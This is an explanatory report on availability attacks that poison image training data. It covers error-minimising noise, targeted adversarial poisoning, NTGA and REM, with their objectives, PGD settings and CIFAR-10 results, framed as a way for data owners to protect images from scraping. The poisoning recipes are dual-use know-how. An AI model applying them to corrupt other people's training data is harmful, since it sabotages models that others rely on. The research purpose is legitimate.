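# Error-minimising noise and related availability attacks (TAP, NTGA, REM): how they differ and what each assumes about the victim model

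## What an availability attack is and how its success is measured

An availability attack is a change to training data that lowers the accuracy of models later trained on it. A person looking at the altered data notices little or nothing, but the trained model does badly on new data in general, not just on a few chosen inputs. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into categories, and much of it treats the attack as a form of protection. Companies scrape photographs from the web to train commercial models, often without asking. People who altered their pictures before posting them could, in principle, make the scraped copies worthless for training. Lawsuits and regulation respond only after the misuse, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, so a technical measure has to be in place before the pictures are released.

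Four methods from 2021 and 2022 recur throughout this literature: error-minimising noise (EM), targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), neural tangent generalisation attacks (NTGA) and robust error-minimising noise (REM). All four add a faint pattern of noise to the training images. They differ in how they compute the noise and in what they assume about the model that will be trained on those images.

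An availability attack involves a data owner, who adds noise to images, and a victim, who obtains the altered images and trains a model on them. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a game. The owner starts with a clean training set drawn from some underlying population of images, then slightly alters some or all of the images without changing their labels. The victim trains a model on the resulting set and is left with whatever errors the model makes on unaltered images.

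The owner can add noise only before uploading the images. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced EM, therefore assumes that the owner can neither interfere with the victim's training nor revise the noise later. The victim, however, can choose any architecture, blur or recolour the images, or switch to a training method invented after the upload.

The success of an availability attack is measured by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the victim's model classifies correctly. Lower clean accuracy means stronger protection. The usual baseline is the accuracy the same network reaches when trained on unaltered data, which is about 94 or 95 per cent for common networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Random guessing scores 10 per cent there. Training accuracy is not a useful measure because,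 as Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, the model may fit the altered images very well and still fail on new ones. A victim who sets aside some of the altered images for validation may also miss the problem, because those images carry the same sort of noise.

The measure works best when the owner controls the entire training set, as most experiments assume. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, the paper behind TAP, consider a social media company that alters every picture before publishing it. A single person with a few hundred photographs controls only part of the training set. Fowl and colleagues find that a model trained on a mix of altered and clean images is about as accurate as one trained on the clean images alone. Overall accuracy can therefore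 stay high because of other people's images, even though the owner's contribute nothing. For this reason, in face recognition they report accuracy on the protected people's faces.

### What the owner may change

All four methods leave the labels unchanged, and a picture of a hen still looks like a hen to a person. The security literature calls such attacks "clean-label". They are harder for the owner to build than attacks that may also change labels, according to *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021), because labels affect the loss as much as the images do. (The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce; it is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability.) However, people can still use the pictures as before, and the victim can't repair the data by checking the labels. Tao and colleagues point out that altered images keep their effect even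 when experts have labelled them correctly.

The noise budget limits how much each value in an image may change. A digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets each number go up or down by at most 8, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget is written as a fraction because software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, where 8/255 is about 0.031. This is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the noise, which is the largest change to any single value. It doesn't limit how many values change, so the noise may alter all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels with three numbers each).

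Huang and colleagues call a change of 8/255 invisible, citing earlier work. Fowl and colleagues describe 4/255 as "almost imperceptible", which suggests some doubt about 8/255, and they advise a smaller budget for more faithful images. Budgets also vary by dataset. Yuan and Wu used 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 0.1 (about 25 levels out of 255) on ImageNet photographs, and 0.3 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. A limit on each pixel value only approximates what people can see. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), on which most of this work builds, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used the same kind of limit and named fuller measures of visual similarity as an important direction for research.

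### The ideal objective, and why deep networks put it out of reach

It is easy enough to write down what the owner wants. Let $x_i$ be a training image with label $y_i$, let $\delta_i$ be its noise and $\varepsilon$ the budget, and let $F(x;\theta)$ be a network with weights $\theta$. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\mathcal{D}$ for the population of clean images, Fowl and colleagues state the problem as

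$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i).$$

In the top line, the owner chooses noise that gives the finished model a high loss on clean images. In the bottom line, the victim trains that model as well as possible on the altered images. This is a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. Loss replaces accuracy because it varies smoothly with the weights, whereas accuracy changes in jumps. The owner doesn't have the whole population of clean images, so they use a sample. Yuan and Wu set aside 15 per cent of the training images for this purpose.

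The problem can be solved exactly for some older kinds of model, such as logistic regression and support vector machines. These models are convex, meaning that any point where training can improve no further is also the best point overall, so the owner can replace the inner training run with the equations that describe such a point. This isn't possible for deep networks, and Yuan and Wu report that attacks built on convex models don't carry over to them.

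That leaves gradients: work out how the clean loss would change if each pixel value of each training image moved a little, then move them all in the harmful direction. The trouble is that the noise acts on every step of training. Suppose the victim uses plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, so that $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,\delta)$. Differentiating both sides gives

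$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\delta}=\left(I-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta^2}\right)\frac{d\theta_t}{d\delta}-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta}.$$

The term with $d\theta_t/d\delta$ carries forward the noise's influence on all earlier steps, and the last term adds the noise's influence on the current step. To get the exact gradient, the owner has to run the whole training, keep or reconstruct every intermediate state, and work backwards through all of them. A hundred passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in batches of 128 take about 39,000 steps. The owner must repeat this whole process for each adjustment of the noise, which is why Fowl and colleagues call the direct approach intractable.

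The word now needs some qualification. Ordinary automatic differentiation would need terabytes of storage even for training on MNIST, but *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that computes the exact gradient with far less. It saves a few training states and reruns stretches of training to recover the rest. Each gradient takes about $1+\log_k T$ training runs, where $T$ is the number of steps and $k$ is a constant the user picks. With $k=10$ and 1,000 steps, that is four runs.

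Standard training gave them gradients that were often infinite and mostly useless, so they altered the training procedure until its results varied smoothly with the data. Replacing 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images then lowered accuracy from 92 to 78 per cent, or to 83 per cent when the same images were used in ordinary training. But their images only needed valid pixel values, and their method could also change the labels. This differs from the data owner's problem, which is to make tiny changes across a whole dataset while keeping the labels fixed.

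Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, had settled for an approximation, DeepConfuse, and Tao and colleagues credit them with the first demonstration that such attacks can work on deep networks at all. They train a second network, a noise generator $g_\xi$ with weights $\xi$, which takes an image and outputs noise for it. Its last layer produces values between −1 and 1 and multiplies them by the budget, so the noise can't exceed the limit. A stand-in classifier $f_\theta$ plays the victim. Simply alternating updates between the two networks did not converge, so Feng and colleagues split each round in two. The classifier first trains from scratch on altered images while the program records its weights and its batch of data at every step. The program then goes back over the record. At each saved point it takes one imagined training step on the altered batch, measures the clean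 loss after that step, and adjusts the generator to raise it:

$$\theta'=\theta_i-\alpha_f\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_i}(x_i+g_\xi(x_i)),y_i\big),\qquad \xi\leftarrow\xi+\alpha_g\nabla_\xi\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta'}(x),y\big).$$

Here $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_g$ are the step sizes of the classifier and the generator. The derivative now passes through one training step, whereas the exact calculation would pass through thousands. It therefore misses the benefit of noise that does little at once but steers the weights badly a thousand steps later. Feng and colleagues ran 500 of these rounds. (A lighter version updates a copy of the generator while the classifier trains, so it needs no record.) The attack cut a small network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77 to 29 per cent with a budget of 0.032. It was also slow. Fowl and colleagues put the computing time at five to seven days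 on a graphics processor for simple datasets.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The four later methods avoid this expense by changing the problem. What they share is a tool for computing noise, projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard way to attack a finished network. In the notation of Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, the paper that introduced REM, one step is

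$$\delta^{(k)}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\Big[\delta^{(k-1)}+c\cdot\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial\delta}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k-1)}),y\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss $\ell$. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the same amount $\alpha$. The step raises the loss when $c=+1$ and lowers it when $c=-1$, though both are called "descent". The projection $\Pi$ then clips any change that exceeds the budget $\rho$. With a step of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. The network's weights don't change, so each step needs only one forward and one backward pass.

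PGD is a local search, so it could get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended in different places but at very similar losses, so the researchers concluded that other methods relying on gradients alone would probably do no better. This is good evidence about how well PGD raises the loss of a fixed network, but it doesn't show that the resulting noise is the best choice for spoiling the training of a new one.

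PGD also drives the victim's most important countermeasure. Standard training fits a model to the images as given, and models that come out of it often fail when someone adds PGD noise to a test image. Adversarial training is the usual remedy. It solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho_a}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big),$$

where the $\delta_i$ now belong to the victim and $\rho_a$ is the training radius, the size of the perturbations it uses. The maximum picks out the perturbation that the current model handles worst, and the minimum adjusts the weights to handle it. In practice the victim runs PGD with $c=+1$ on a batch of images, trains on the perturbed batch, and does the same for the next, so the perturbations keep changing along with the model.

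Fowl and colleagues distinguish adversarial training from training on images that an owner has already altered with PGD. The owner's noise is fixed at release, and a model in standard training only has to fit those exact pixels. Adversarial training recomputes its perturbations throughout, which pushes the model to give the right label everywhere in a small region around each training image. If the victim uses it on altered data, that region surrounds the altered image. The clean original is never further away than the noise budget, so it lies inside the region when the training radius is at least as large as the budget. Tao and colleagues use this to prove that the adversarial loss on the altered data is an upper bound on the ordinary loss on clean data, and they therefore recommend adversarial training as a defence.

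### Neighbouring techniques and competing names

Availability attacks differ from three similar-looking techniques. A test-time adversarial example alters an input to a trained model without changing the model. A backdoor attack alters training data to plant a trigger pattern, but it leaves accuracy on clean images intact, so Huang and colleagues reject it as a means of protection. A watermark, or provenance mark, helps an owner show later that someone used the data, according to Zhang and colleagues, but training on the data still works.

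Papers use different names for these attacks. Tao and colleagues call them "delusive attacks", while Yuan and Wu call them "generalization attacks" and note in a footnote that the security community calls these availability attacks. Huang and colleagues' term "unlearnable examples" strictly means the altered images, but it has become a name for the whole field, as has "unlearnable data", used in Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*. This report uses "availability attack" to cover all of these. The names of the parties are more confusing, because "defender" means the data owner in Huang and colleagues' paper and the victim in Tao and colleagues' paper. This report uses "data owner" and "victim" to avoid the ambiguity.

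Since the owner can't see the victim's model, they compute the noise on their own model, called the surrogate, "source model" or "crafting model". EM and TAP push the loss on the training images in opposite directions, yet both damage the victim. Only NTGA still optimises the top line of the bilevel problem, the loss on clean images. ResNet-18, in the table, is a common image network of moderate size.

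| Method | Introduced by | What the owner minimises or maximises | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | Huang and colleagues | Minimises the training loss, over both the noise and the surrogate's weights | A ResNet-18 that trains in alternation with the noise |
| TAP | Fowl and colleagues | Maximises the loss on the true label, or minimises the loss on a wrong label assigned to each class | A network with fixed weights, already trained on clean images |
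| NTGA | Yuan and Wu | Maximises the predicted loss on clean validation images | A formula for the average prediction of infinitely wide networks |
| REM | Fu and colleagues | Minimises the training loss that remains after a worst-case perturbation has raised it | A ResNet-18 in adversarial training on the altered images |

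## Error-minimising noise (EM): lowering the training loss in advance

When a network already classifies an image correctly and confidently, the loss on that image is low, and training on it barely changes the weights. Huang and colleagues therefore reasoned that if the owner lowers the loss of every image before releasing it, the victim's training will have little left to correct, and the model will learn little about what the images show. In EM, the owner lowers the training loss, as the victim does, but by changing the images instead of the weights.

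### The objective

Let each image $x_i$ have its own noise $\delta_i$, and let the surrogate $F$ have weights $\theta$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner minimisation finds the noise that most lowers an image's loss under the surrogate's current weights. The outer minimisation trains the surrogate on the images with that noise added. The objective doesn't include the loss on clean images, so the owner relies on a low training loss to cause harm.

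Both minima act on the same quantity, so they amount to one joint minimisation over weights and noise, and their order doesn't matter. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021), for example, puts the minimisation over noise outside the one over weights. Because the minimisation is joint, a large network can bring the objective close to zero without any noise, by fitting CIFAR-10's training images almost perfectly, which leaves the images as useful to the victim as before.

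A low value of the objective therefore does not guarantee protection, which depends heavily on how the owner reaches that value. For this reason, Huang and colleagues limit the surrogate's training so that most of the reduction in loss has to come from the noise.

### The algorithm

The procedure alternates between the weights and the noise. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, where every image gets its own pattern, Huang and colleagues' settings give the following loop:

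1. Add the current noise to the images and train the surrogate on them for $M=10$ batches.
2. Hold the weights fixed and go through the whole training set. On each image, take $T=20$ PGD steps with $c=-1$, the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Work out the surrogate's error rate on the altered images. If it is below $\lambda=0.01$, stop and release the images. Otherwise keep the noise and go back to step 1.

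In Huang and colleagues' released code, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget. Twenty steps are just enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other, so a later round can completely reverse what an earlier round did.

The schedule devotes far more computation to the noise than to the surrogate. With 128 images to a batch, step 1 trains the surrogate on 1,280 images, under 3 per cent of the training set. Step 2 then computes twenty gradients for each of the 50,000 images. This schedule limits the surrogate's training, so its weights never change much before the noise is updated again.

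Fu and colleagues describe the method slightly differently. They call the surrogate a "noise generator", train it with the objective above, and then use it to compute the noise for each image. The difference matters little for what follows, since in both versions the released noise is whatever is easiest for a briefly trained ResNet-18 to classify.

EM is also fairly fast. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, EM took 1,650 seconds (just under half an hour), compared with about 11 hours for TAP and 15 for REM.

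### One pattern per image or one per class

The owner can also compute a single pattern for each class and add it to every image in that class, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten patterns. To update a class's pattern, the owner adds it to an image from that class, takes a PGD step to lower the loss on that image, subtracts the original image, and clips the result to the budget. The owner repeats this for every image in the class, starting each time from the updated pattern, and carries the pattern over from one round to the next.

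The released code uses one PGD step per image here instead of twenty, and it stops at an error rate of 10 per cent instead of 1. One step is enough because a class has thousands of images. Ten consecutive steps in the same direction take a pixel value to its limit, while steps in opposite directions cancel. The pattern therefore settles on changes that lower the loss across the class rather than for any particular image.

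Someone who keeps posting new pictures can easily protect them with class-wise noise, since they can add a ready-made pattern without running a network. Its weakness is that every image in the class carries the same pattern. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) shows that a victim can estimate such patterns with a linear model and project them out of the data.

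### A worked example with a linear classifier

A change of 8/255 is hard to see but can greatly change the loss, as a linear classifier shows. The classifier computes $w\cdot x+b$ from the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to separate two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The margin $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the answer is right, and the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose the weights have an average absolute value of 0.05 and the image starts with a margin of 1, so its loss is 0.31.

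The noise that raises the margin most moves every value by the full budget in the helpful direction:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,y\,\operatorname{sign}(w),\qquad \Delta m=\varepsilon\sum_{j=1}^{3072}|w_j|=\frac{8}{255}\times3072\times0.05\approx4.8.$$

Each of the 3,072 pixel values adds only about 0.0016 to the margin, but together they raise it from 1 to about 5.8. The loss falls from 0.31 to about 0.003.

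The gradient falls along with the loss. For the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is the image multiplied by $-y/(1+e^{m})$. The noise reduces the size of this factor from 0.27 to 0.003, so the altered image moves the weights about ninety times less than the original did.

In this example, the best $\delta$ depends on the label and the weights but not on the image, so sample-wise and class-wise noise are the same for a linear classifier. They differ for deep networks because the gradient with respect to the pixels changes from one image to the next.

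Real photographs are too varied for a linear classifier to handle well. It can fit only 47 per cent of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, according to *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023). Noise computed on a linear classifier still works against deep networks. Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on clean images and used it to compute noise with a budget of 8/255. Their objective had one part that made the label easy to read from the noise and another that made the picture less informative. A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting images reached 13 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 92 per cent when trained on unaltered data. The second part of the objective means their method isn't EM, but the result suggests that the linear arithmetic is relevant to deep networks too.

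### The 2021 results

Huang and colleagues computed all their noise on a ResNet-18 surrogate, then trained four victims from scratch: a ResNet-18, the older and simpler VGG-11, the deeper ResNet-50, and DenseNet-121, which connects its layers differently. The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers, sorted by digit), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In the main result, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.77 to 19.93 per cent with sample-wise noise. The table gives clean accuracy after training on the altered data, in per cent, with sample-wise noise first and class-wise noise second.

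| Victim | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 36 / 23 | 29 / 17 | 18 / 7 | 11 / 2 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 / 9 | 20 / 16 | 15 / 4 | 12 / 3 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 / 9 | 19 / 13 | 12 / 4 | 11 / 3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 / 9 | 20 / 15 | 14 / 5 | 15 / 3 |

The noise also works against networks that the owner never used, although it is somewhat weaker against VGG-11 on the three datasets of small images. Class-wise noise is usually stronger than sample-wise noise, and the gap is widest on the two datasets with 100 classes, where random guessing scores 1 per cent. On CIFAR-100, sample-wise noise lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy from its normal 71 per cent to 15, still well above chance, while class-wise noise lowers it to 4.

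Later measurements of test accuracy under sample-wise EM on CIFAR-10 are a little higher. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, report 24 per cent for a ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues report 25 per cent, or 21 if the victim leaves out the usual random flips and crops. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, generated new noise with Huang and colleagues' code and got 33 per cent. The size of the effect evidently depends on details of the noise run and the training schedule, but all these results are far below the normal 94 per cent.

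### Random noise and early stopping

Huang and colleagues compared EM with random noise to test whether the optimisation is needed or any noise of this size would do. When each image gets its own random pattern, the victim is almost unaffected. Zhu and colleagues measure 94.1 per cent clean accuracy with such noise and 94.5 per cent without it. A random pattern that occurs only once doesn't help predict the label, so the victim has to learn from the pictures. Huang and colleagues also found noise that raises the loss much weaker than EM, but Fowl and colleagues later overturned that result with TAP.

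Random noise works much better when all images of a class share one pattern, because the pattern then identifies the class even without optimisation. Huang and colleagues object that the victim can stop training early. Clean accuracy rises for a while before it collapses, so a victim who keeps the best model from along the way gets a usable one. In their 2022 experiments, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured this effect by training a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and recording both the final and the highest clean accuracy.

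| Noise | Highest clean accuracy | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EM, sample-wise | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| EM, class-wise | 33.2% | 19.2% |
| Random, class-wise | 66.6% | 11.6% |
| Four coloured squares, class-wise | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Random class-wise noise reduces the victim model's final accuracy more than either form of EM does. With perfect early stopping, however, the model reaches 67 per cent accuracy under random noise, twice as high as under EM. The optimisation therefore makes the noise take effect sooner, which helps the attacker if the victim can stop training early. To do so, the victim needs some clean images to tell when accuracy is highest.

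In the last row, the pattern for each class is a two-by-two grid of randomly coloured squares, made without a surrogate or gradients, and it does better than class-wise EM on both measures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues admit that such grids are slightly visible, so using them instead of EM has a drawback. Still, their performance makes it hard to argue that class-wise protection depends on minimising a surrogate's error.

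### Noise from another dataset

Huang and colleagues also computed class-wise noise on ImageNet photographs and added it to CIFAR-10 images. The noise still prevented a model from learning to classify clean images. An owner with only a few pictures could therefore use noise computed on a public dataset and wouldn't need a large collection of their own to train a surrogate.

A pattern fitted to ImageNet photographs can't depend on anything specific to CIFAR-10's airplanes or frogs, so its effect must come from the pattern itself and its consistent pairing with a label. This agrees with the linear example, where the best noise doesn't depend on the picture, and with the success of the coloured squares.

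### Is there really "nothing to learn"?

Huang and colleagues argue that a model can learn little from an image if its loss is low, and that because the noise makes the loss low, a model trained on the altered images learns little. Fu and colleagues later adopted the same reasoning for REM. Five years after the original paper, Zhu and colleagues still say that the existing methods rest mainly on heuristics and lack a convincing explanation.

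The first premise is correct for a single model at a single moment. Let $p_y$ be the probability that a network gives to the correct label, so that the usual loss is $-\log p_y$. The absolute values of the gradient at the network's outputs then add up to $2(1-p_y)$, which is never more than twice the loss, so a very low loss means a very small gradient at the outputs.

The loss on an image, and so how much a model can learn from it, depends on the model as well as the image. A network that has finished training on clean CIFAR-10 has a loss close to zero on most of its training images. A new network trained on the same images still learns to classify with 94 per cent accuracy, because its own loss on them starts high.

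The problem with the second premise is that EM lowers the loss for the surrogate, whose weights were trained together with the noise, but the victim starts from random weights. With ten classes, the victim's initial loss is therefore about $\ln 10\approx2.3$, the value for random guessing.

In the linear example, if the victim's weights are random, unrelated to the surrogate's, and about the same size, the noise raises the margin at some pixels and lowers it at others, and these contributions nearly cancel. The noise shifts the victim's margin by roughly 0.1 in either direction, compared with 4.8 for the surrogate. At the start of training, the victim's loss is therefore about the same on the altered images as on clean ones.

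So the victim has to learn to use the noise first. In the linear case this happens very quickly. Start the victim's weights at zero and take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the whole training set. Each altered image, multiplied by its label, pulls the weights towards itself with strength $\tfrac12$. The pictures differ, so their pulls partly cancel. The noise, multiplied by the label, is $\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$ for every image in both classes, so its pulls add up completely. After one step, the noise by itself contributes

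$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\times3072\approx1.5\,\eta$$

to the margin of every training image. With $\eta=1$ that is already more than the clean margin of 1 in the original example. Further steps increase it, the loss drops, and the gradients shrink for the picture and the noise alike.

This suggests instead that the victim model has plenty to learn at first, but learns the noise faster than the pictures. Once it has learned the noise, the loss is too low for the pictures to matter much. This explanation can be tested by measuring how quickly the model learns each.

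Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, tracked a ResNet-18 as it trained on an unlearnable version of CIFAR-10. Training accuracy and accuracy on clean images rose together for the first few epochs, so the model was learning real features of the images. After the third epoch, training accuracy rose sharply and clean accuracy fell. They also copied layers from a network trained on clean data and froze them while training the rest on altered images. Freezing early layers preserved clean accuracy better than freezing late ones, which suggests that most of the damage begins in the early layers.

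Liu and colleagues tested what the victim ends up using. They took the noise from one training image, added it to a different image, and checked whether the trained model gave the label that belonged to the noise. Models trained on EM data often did, even when the picture was a clean test image that the model had never seen. A model that had truly found nothing to learn couldn't do this. (Whether such noise is best understood as a shortcut is a larger question, which a later section takes up.)

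Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 25 kinds of noise in 2022 and found that the earlier the epoch in which the victim's training loss first fell below 0.5, the lower the victim's highest clean accuracy tended to be. This is only a correlation, and several of the 25 kinds are close variants, but it's what we would expect if the revised argument is right. It also suggests that the owner could instead target the loss of a new network early in training, which EM's objective doesn't measure directly.

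The conclusion that the victim learns little about the pictures is better supported than the reasoning behind it. Low clean accuracy can't establish that conclusion, because a network may have learned useful features in its earlier layers that its last layer doesn't use. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues checked for this by saving the victim's weights after every epoch, replacing the last layer and training only that layer on 5,000 clean images. An untrained ResNet-18 reaches 36 per cent clean accuracy under this procedure. The best result was 40 per cent for a victim of sample-wise EM and 34 per cent for a victim of class-wise EM, slightly below the untrained network.

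Victim models trained with random class-wise noise did far better on the same test, reaching 67 per cent at best, although their ordinary clean accuracy had collapsed. EM therefore keeps most of the useful features out of the network, which random noise fails to do. Some features still get through, since even the victims of class-wise EM noise had a lower test loss than the untrained network (2.04 against 2.38).

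## Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP): adding features of the wrong class

EM noise makes each image easier for the surrogate to classify correctly, whereas TAP pushes each image towards a wrong class and can lower the victim's clean accuracy further than EM noise does. Fowl and colleagues used ordinary adversarial examples, with their true labels, as training data. They call this "adversarial poisoning", or class-targeted adversarial poisoning when the owner picks the wrong class in advance. The name TAP comes from later papers, including those by Fu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues.

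### The two objectives

Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of a surrogate that the owner has already trained on clean images. In the untargeted form, the owner raises the surrogate's loss on the true labels:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big).$$

In the targeted form, the owner lowers the loss on wrong labels:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big).$$

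Here $g$ is a permutation of the class labels with no fixed points, so it maps each class to a different class and no two classes to the same one. For example, it might map dogs to cats, cats to ships, and so on, with some other class mapped to dogs. The owner uses $g(y_i)$ only to compute the noise and releases the image with its true label $y_i$.

With the usual loss, $-\log p_y$, the untargeted form only lowers the probability of the true class, so the surrogate may classify one dog as a cat and another as a horse. The targeted form pushes every dog towards the same wrong class.

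TAP does not solve a bilevel problem, even approximately. The weights $\theta^*$ stay fixed as the noise changes, and neither formula includes the victim's training or the loss on clean images. *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop version of the paper, describes this as replacing the bilevel problem with an adversarial example problem. Whether the replacement harms the victim therefore has to be tested experimentally.

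Fu and colleagues' description of TAP has a maximum where the targeted objective needs a minimum. An implementation that followed it literally would push each image away from the assigned wrong class, and most images could satisfy that objective by staying in their own class.

### How the owner computes the noise

The owner trains the surrogate normally, freezes it, and runs 250 steps of PGD on each image. Fu and colleagues use a step size of 1/125 of the noise budget in their reimplementation, so 250 steps are just enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. EM's twenty steps, each a tenth of the budget, cover the same distance, but TAP recalculates the gradient far more often.

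Each step also includes differentiable data augmentation. Victims usually flip, shift and crop their training images at random, which could spoil noise that only works when every pixel is in its original place. The owner therefore applies a random transformation $t$ to the altered image before passing it to the surrogate. Because $t$ is differentiable, the owner can still compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}(F(t(x+\delta);\theta^*),\cdot)$ with respect to $\delta$. Over many steps, this favours noise that works in many positions.

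For CIFAR-10, TAP needs one training run and 12.5 million gradients (250 for each of 50,000 images). Tao and colleagues independently devised a very similar attack, and needed 26 minutes to train the surrogate and 13 to compute the noise. For TAP itself, Fu and colleagues report half an hour, while Liu and colleagues measured 11 hours. Differences in hardware and code may explain the gap, but it makes published timings for TAP only a rough guide.

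### The linear example with the sign reversed

In the linear example from the section on EM, the noise added about 4.8 to an image's margin. Reversing its sign gives

$$\delta=-\varepsilon\,y\,\operatorname{sign}(w),\qquad m:\ 1\ \to\ 1-4.8=-3.8.$$

The loss rises from 0.31 to about 3.8, and the surrogate now gives the wrong class a probability of about 98 per cent. To a person the picture looks the same, and its label is still correct. (With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the targeted and untargeted forms coincide.)

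In the direction $w$, the altered images of class $+1$ lie where the clean images of class $-1$ were, and vice versa. A victim model trained on the altered images can get a low training loss by learning this direction with the wrong sign. It then treats the ordinary features of a clean image as evidence for the wrong class.

Tao and colleagues analyse this effect in a simple statistical model. Each example has a label $y=\pm1$, one strong feature with mean $y$, and $d$ weak features with mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. Every feature has standard deviation $\sigma$. The weak features are called non-robust because a small change can reverse the label each one indicates, but together they carry a lot of information about the label.

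Shifting each weak feature by $2\eta$ towards the wrong label changes its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The best classifier for the altered data then gives the weak features negative weights. For $\sigma=1$, its accuracy on clean data works out as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-d\eta^2}{\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\eta=0.01$ and $d=30{,}000$, so that $d\eta^2=3$, the classifier gets 98 per cent of the altered data right but only 16 per cent of the clean data, far below the 50 per cent of a coin toss. The strong feature is still there and still correct, but the weak ones outvote it.

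Shifting the weak features by the same amount towards the *correct* label does much less harm. The classifier then relies on them too heavily, but it uses them in the right direction and still classifies 97 per cent of clean data correctly. Tao and colleagues prove that shifting towards the wrong label always does more damage in this model.

The same ordering appears with real networks. When a fixed network trained on clean images generates the noise, pushing images towards a wrong class works much better than pushing them towards their own. With sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 15.7 per cent clean accuracy when the noise pushed images towards a fixed wrong class, and 61.4 per cent when it pushed them towards their own class. EM also pushes images towards their own class, yet it brings accuracy down to around 20 per cent. The main difference is that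 EM trains its surrogate on the altered images while making the noise, which suggests that this joint training, rather than low loss as such, accounts for most of EM's effect.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues computed untargeted noise on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255 and trained new ResNet-18 victims on the perturbed images. They compared this noise with other methods at the same budget.

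| Noise in the training images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random | 90.52% |
| TensorClog, which tries to make the victim's gradients vanish | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment, which steers the victim's training gradients towards a harmful direction | 36.83% |
| EM | 19.93% |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted | 6.25% |

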